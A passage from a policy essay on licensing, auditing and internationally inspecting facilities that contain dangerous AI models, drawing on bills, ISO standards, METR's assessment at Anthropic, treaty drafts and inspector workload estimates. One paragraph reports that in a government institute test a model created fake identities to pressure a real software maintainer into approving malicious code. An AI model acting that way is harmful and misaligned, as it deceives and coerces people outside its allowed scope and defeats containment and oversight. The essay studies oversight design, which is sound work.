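The SAFE AI Act is the closest fit. Its sponsors want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, and would leave states free to go further, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

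The original FRONTIER Act scaled a developer's duties to its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That may be sensible for companies, but it would be the wrong rule for containment, because a small university laboratory with a copy of the most dangerous model would have the lightest duties.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A licence instead requires the applicant to show that the site is safe, and the state can refuse without proving that disaster is close. Licensing seems the better rule for a building that exists to hold systems the law forbids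 everywhere else, though people can reasonably disagree about which rule suits a chatbot with millions of users.

### Private auditors and what they could audit against

Companies can already get certified for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against it. Both fit into the same accreditation chain as the biorisk standard ISO 35001. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025.

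An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like the biorisk certificate, covers only the management system, so a company could earn one without an auditor checking whether anyone could copy the model weights. ISO/IEC 42006 is the more useful precedent because it requires auditors to demonstrate competence before they certify anyone. Regulators could ask the same of firms that test containment, though someone would first have to decide which skills to examine.

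Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose deeper checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine both internal use of models and released products. Four AI Assurance Levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 roughly matches today's limited testing with restricted access, and Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The paper recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally.

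A regulator could use these levels to grade audits and containment tiers to grade sites. It might accept a Level 1 audit for a Tier 2 site that only its own citizens had to trust, but require a Level 4 audit for a Tier 4 site that a rival government had to trust.

The biggest trial of private auditing is about to start. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which a White House task force oversees. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported the adoption of the task force's charter in October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's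 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Board reviews are also scheduled for January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Oddly, companies must choose their auditors a month before anyone has to produce the standards that the auditors would presumably check. None of the reported deadlines is for accrediting the auditors, so each company will in effect decide whether its own auditor is competent. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as "nonbinding", so there is no penalty for being late.

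In a September letter that ARI (2026) published, a coalition of campaign groups had asked the Senate for stronger measures, including compulsory independent audits and government-set safety standards. Schiff (2026), the senator behind the MONITOR Act, also argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies.

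There is also a dispute about who should do the work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. An alternative is to use firms that already audit accounts or test products. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute called AVERI to promote AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that such firms could move into AI safety. They have rules for staying independent of clients, but most have never tested whether a model could escape from a network.

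Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is right about AI systems, but it applies less to buildings. A tester can measure how fast a cable carries data without knowing whether the system would try to undermine human control. An accreditation scheme could start with barriers that can be tested this way and leave the rest to the judgement of an official who takes responsibility for it.

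### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence on what an outsider can see in an AI company comes from METR, a non-profit that had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, conducted some 15 interviews, and used internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

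METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. Midway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

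Even so, the access was useful, because an auditor with only the public report would not have known that the private version differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

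METR worked under different terms on different projects in 2026.

| Project | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, from February | Withdraw silently; redact its own information; not veto the report | Four companies took part openly, with some details removed |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Veto publication; redact anything | Redacted nothing |
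| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based on a single document. The company had its strongest rights to withhold material in that review but did not use them. The November team saw far more, so there was far more to withhold. Inspectors of containment sites should expect the same trade-off between access and publication, because the most important findings will often be unsafe to publish.

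Secrecy of this kind would be tolerable if someone other than the company decided what to cut. When WHO inspects a smallpox repository, it removes the sensitive details from the report itself. A licensing agency could likewise receive the testers' full report and publish a shorter one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly suggests that Congress should want to see all of METR's report and should subpoena Anthropic if necessary.

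An agency that kept such reports would become a target. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got nothing sensitive (METR, 2026). It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). Inspectors of a Tier 4 site would know where its barriers were weakest, so their own offices would need nearly as much security as the site.

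### Government AI institutes

A government institute is a natural choice to hold secrets that a state does not want to entrust to a charity. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading models. Both began by working with companies by agreement, without a regulator's powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight.

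Turning an institute into the licensing agency would save a government from recruiting a second team of scarce experts, but companies might become less candid with the institute. Companies have probably shown these institutes unreleased models partly because the institutes could not punish them for the findings.

A more serious objection is that an institute that tests dangerous systems needs containment too, so if it also issued licences, it would have to decide whether to license itself. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the British institute, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, but the model had still reached someone outside the test, which a containment facility should prevent.

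It would be better for the institute to write the tests and examine the testers, and for another agency to hold the power to license. The institute would then apply for a licence like any other laboratory.

### Proposals for an international body

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else but would not restrict narrow AI. The consortium would be highly secure and would share the benefits among its members. The paper explicitly leaves out the ban's political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing it, so it offers little on verification. The consortium would also have no obvious outside inspector, because every member would own it.

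In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure California uses to define a frontier model, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A technical body could make exceptions, for purposes such as safety evaluations, under its own supervision. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

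MIRI's draft is much more concrete about verification. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The technical body could interview researchers, keep auditors inside selected organisations and carry out inspections when one country suspected another of a violation.

Nearly all of these measures are for catching forbidden work outside the permitted facilities. Neither proposal specifies how a permitted facility should be built or certified. A containment tier could supply that part of a treaty, but it would depend on the treaty to stop people from working elsewhere.

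The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of an AI inspectorate often cite, is a less encouraging precedent than it looks. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, but the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which of their civil facilities to offer. These five include the United States and China, which lead in AI, and neither has ever had to open its most sensitive nuclear sites to the agency.

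### A national licence with international endorsement

The four arrangements have different enough weaknesses that combining them makes sense. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has adopted it. Suppose a university wants to open a Tier 4 site.

1. National law makes it an offence to hold a Tier 3 or Tier 4 system without a licence, whoever built the system and whether or not anyone releases it.
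2. The university applies to a licensing agency and pays a fee.
3. The agency chooses a testing firm and pays it out of the fee. The national accreditation body has already examined the firm, using tests of competence that the government's AI institute wrote.
4. The firm sends its full report to the agency and the university on the same day, so that neither can edit what the other sees.
5. The agency grants a licence for named experiments, for three years at most.
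6. An international commission reads the file and decides whether to endorse the licence. A foreign observer has accompanied the testers.

The last step, adapted from the poliovirus scheme, lets other countries judge the quality of an inspection without sending a full team of their own.

Suppose the testers find at a later visit that the site's outbound link can carry ten times its permitted limit. They cannot close the site, because a private firm should not have that power, but they must tell the agency the same day. The agency then suspends the licence. If the agency did nothing, the observer would report this to the commission, which could withdraw its endorsement.

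Withdrawing an endorsement would matter only if sites benefited from having it. Treaty members could agree to send restricted models and advanced chips only to endorsed sites. A site would then have a practical reason to care about its endorsement, as vaccine manufacturers have a practical reason to care about selling abroad.

The design's main weakness is delay. American facilities waited an average of 19 months for an interim poliovirus certificate, long enough for a leading AI model to become obsolete. The commission would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if it misses it. Treating a missed deadline as refusal would let a hostile member block a rival's research by delaying its review, while treating it as approval could let the commission's failures go unnoticed. One option is to let work start under the national licence alone and require the commission's endorsement at the first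 renewal, though this would leave facilities under purely national control for up to three years.

### How many inspectors would this take?

Two real cases give a range for the inspection workload. A typical audit of an American poliovirus facility took nine auditor-days, not counting planning and writing. METR's study of Anthropic took about 2.5 people working five days a week for 11 weeks, or roughly 138 person-days. The poliovirus audit checked a laboratory against a fixed list of requirements, while METR's study was an open-ended investigation of a company. A Tier 3 site might need something like the poliovirus audit, and a Tier 4 site might need both kinds of review.

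We assume 20 sites worldwide, 14 at Tier 3 and 6 at Tier 4. Each Tier 3 site gets one nine-day audit a year, which we count as 18 days to cover planning and writing. Each Tier 4 site gets one long assessment and four nine-day visits. The commission spends five days on each site's file.

| Work in one year | Sites | Days per site | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 annual audit | 14 | 18 | 252 |
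| Tier 4 long assessment | 6 | 138 | 828 |
| Tier 4 short visits | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| International review | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| **Total** | | | **1,396** |

If each inspector spends 110 days a year on this work and the rest on training, travel and keeping up with the field, the work requires about 13 inspectors. If all 20 sites were at Tier 4, it would require 3,580 days and 33 inspectors. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors spend roughly 14,000 days a year in the field.

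The cost would be small too. AVERI told Fortune that $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 13 inspectors would cost about $6 million a year, or $300,000 per site. People who can audit a Tier 4 network may cost several times as much as think tank staff like AVERI's, but even $30 million a year would be a small expense for the companies and governments that build advanced AI.

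The total of 13 inspectors is misleading because countries would not share a single pool. If five countries had sites, each would have fewer than three inspectors, and a team that small could hardly include a network specialist, a hardware engineer and someone who understands how models behave. Each country would need its own team of perhaps eight people at minimum, or 40 worldwide. Friendly countries could avoid much of this duplication by recognising one another's accredited testers, but rival countries would not accept each other's.

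### Capture, with and without money

Forty people may still be hard to find. METR says it has worked with five large AI companies, partners with Britain's institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. When several governments and most of the industry rely on one small charity, its mistakes are likely to affect all of them at once. Anthropic is widening the pool of evaluators by also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and by talking to Hugging Face and others, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

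Scarcity also makes it harder to keep inspectors independent. In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team on site uses the company's equipment and workspace. This is a sensible way to stop secrets from leaving, but it is still a form of dependence. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of the team behind the November assessment, who turned it down. METR disclosed the offer and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

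In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and that disclosure is nowhere near enough. Gyges says that METR shares an office building with staff from AI companies and has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges thinks the comparison fails because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

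METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, which a captured auditor would not do. But METR also acknowledges, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the four-company pilot, that the need for good relations with companies affected its choices, including which redactions to contest. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Because any company could withdraw silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth company did.

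All this happened without a fee. People who worry about capture usually ask who pays the auditor, and Anthropic's draft bill tries to address this by letting companies pay only if the money does not depend on the results. METR's experience suggests that a company's power to refuse entry does at least as much damage as payment. A legal right to inspect would mostly remove that power, since inspectors would no longer need the company's permission.

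Better-paid jobs at the facilities they inspect would still tempt inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and has traditionally moved them on after at most seven years. An AI agency could do the same, and could also bar inspectors for, say, two years from working at a site they had inspected. Each rule reduces the number of people willing to do the work. With 40 posts to fill worldwide, a government might have to accept shorter bans and pay more.

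### Sites that belong to a state

Regulatory capture is worst when the same government owns both the site and the inspectorate. GAO raised this problem about American pathogen laboratories. It would probably be more common in AI, because Tier 4, the highest tier, calls for armed guards and help from national security agencies. Few universities can arrange these, so many Tier 4 sites might be government-owned from the start.

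An agency under a different minister would help a little, as would a rule that the lead tester at a state-owned site must come from an accredited firm in another country. But the government could invoke national security to keep that tester out, and almost certainly would at a site that studied AI weapons. The international commission should then publicly refuse to endorse the site. This would not make the site safer, but it would at least stop the government from presenting a licence it gave itself as if others had checked the site.

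Inspection between rivals is harder still, because someone inspecting an AI laboratory can learn valuable secrets just by looking around. A Russian scientist who watches a smallpox inspection in Atlanta learns little that Russia does not already know. But a Chinese inspector in an American AI laboratory, or an American inspector in a Chinese one, might see a training method on a whiteboard that is worth more than the site itself.

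Rival countries have inspected each other's facilities without going inside. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. They watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no right to move freely inside the plants. The inspections lasted 13 years, continuing after the Soviet Union dissolved.

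Rival states could try something similar with Tier 4 sites. Each could station a few people at the other's site to watch the one outbound link and the doors, and leave the inside to national testers. That would give some assurance that weights were not leaving in bulk, but none that the research was harmless or that no short, dangerous file had left. It would also work only at declared sites. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would need to know where large numbers of AI chips were, which is why so much of MIRI's draft is about tracking them.
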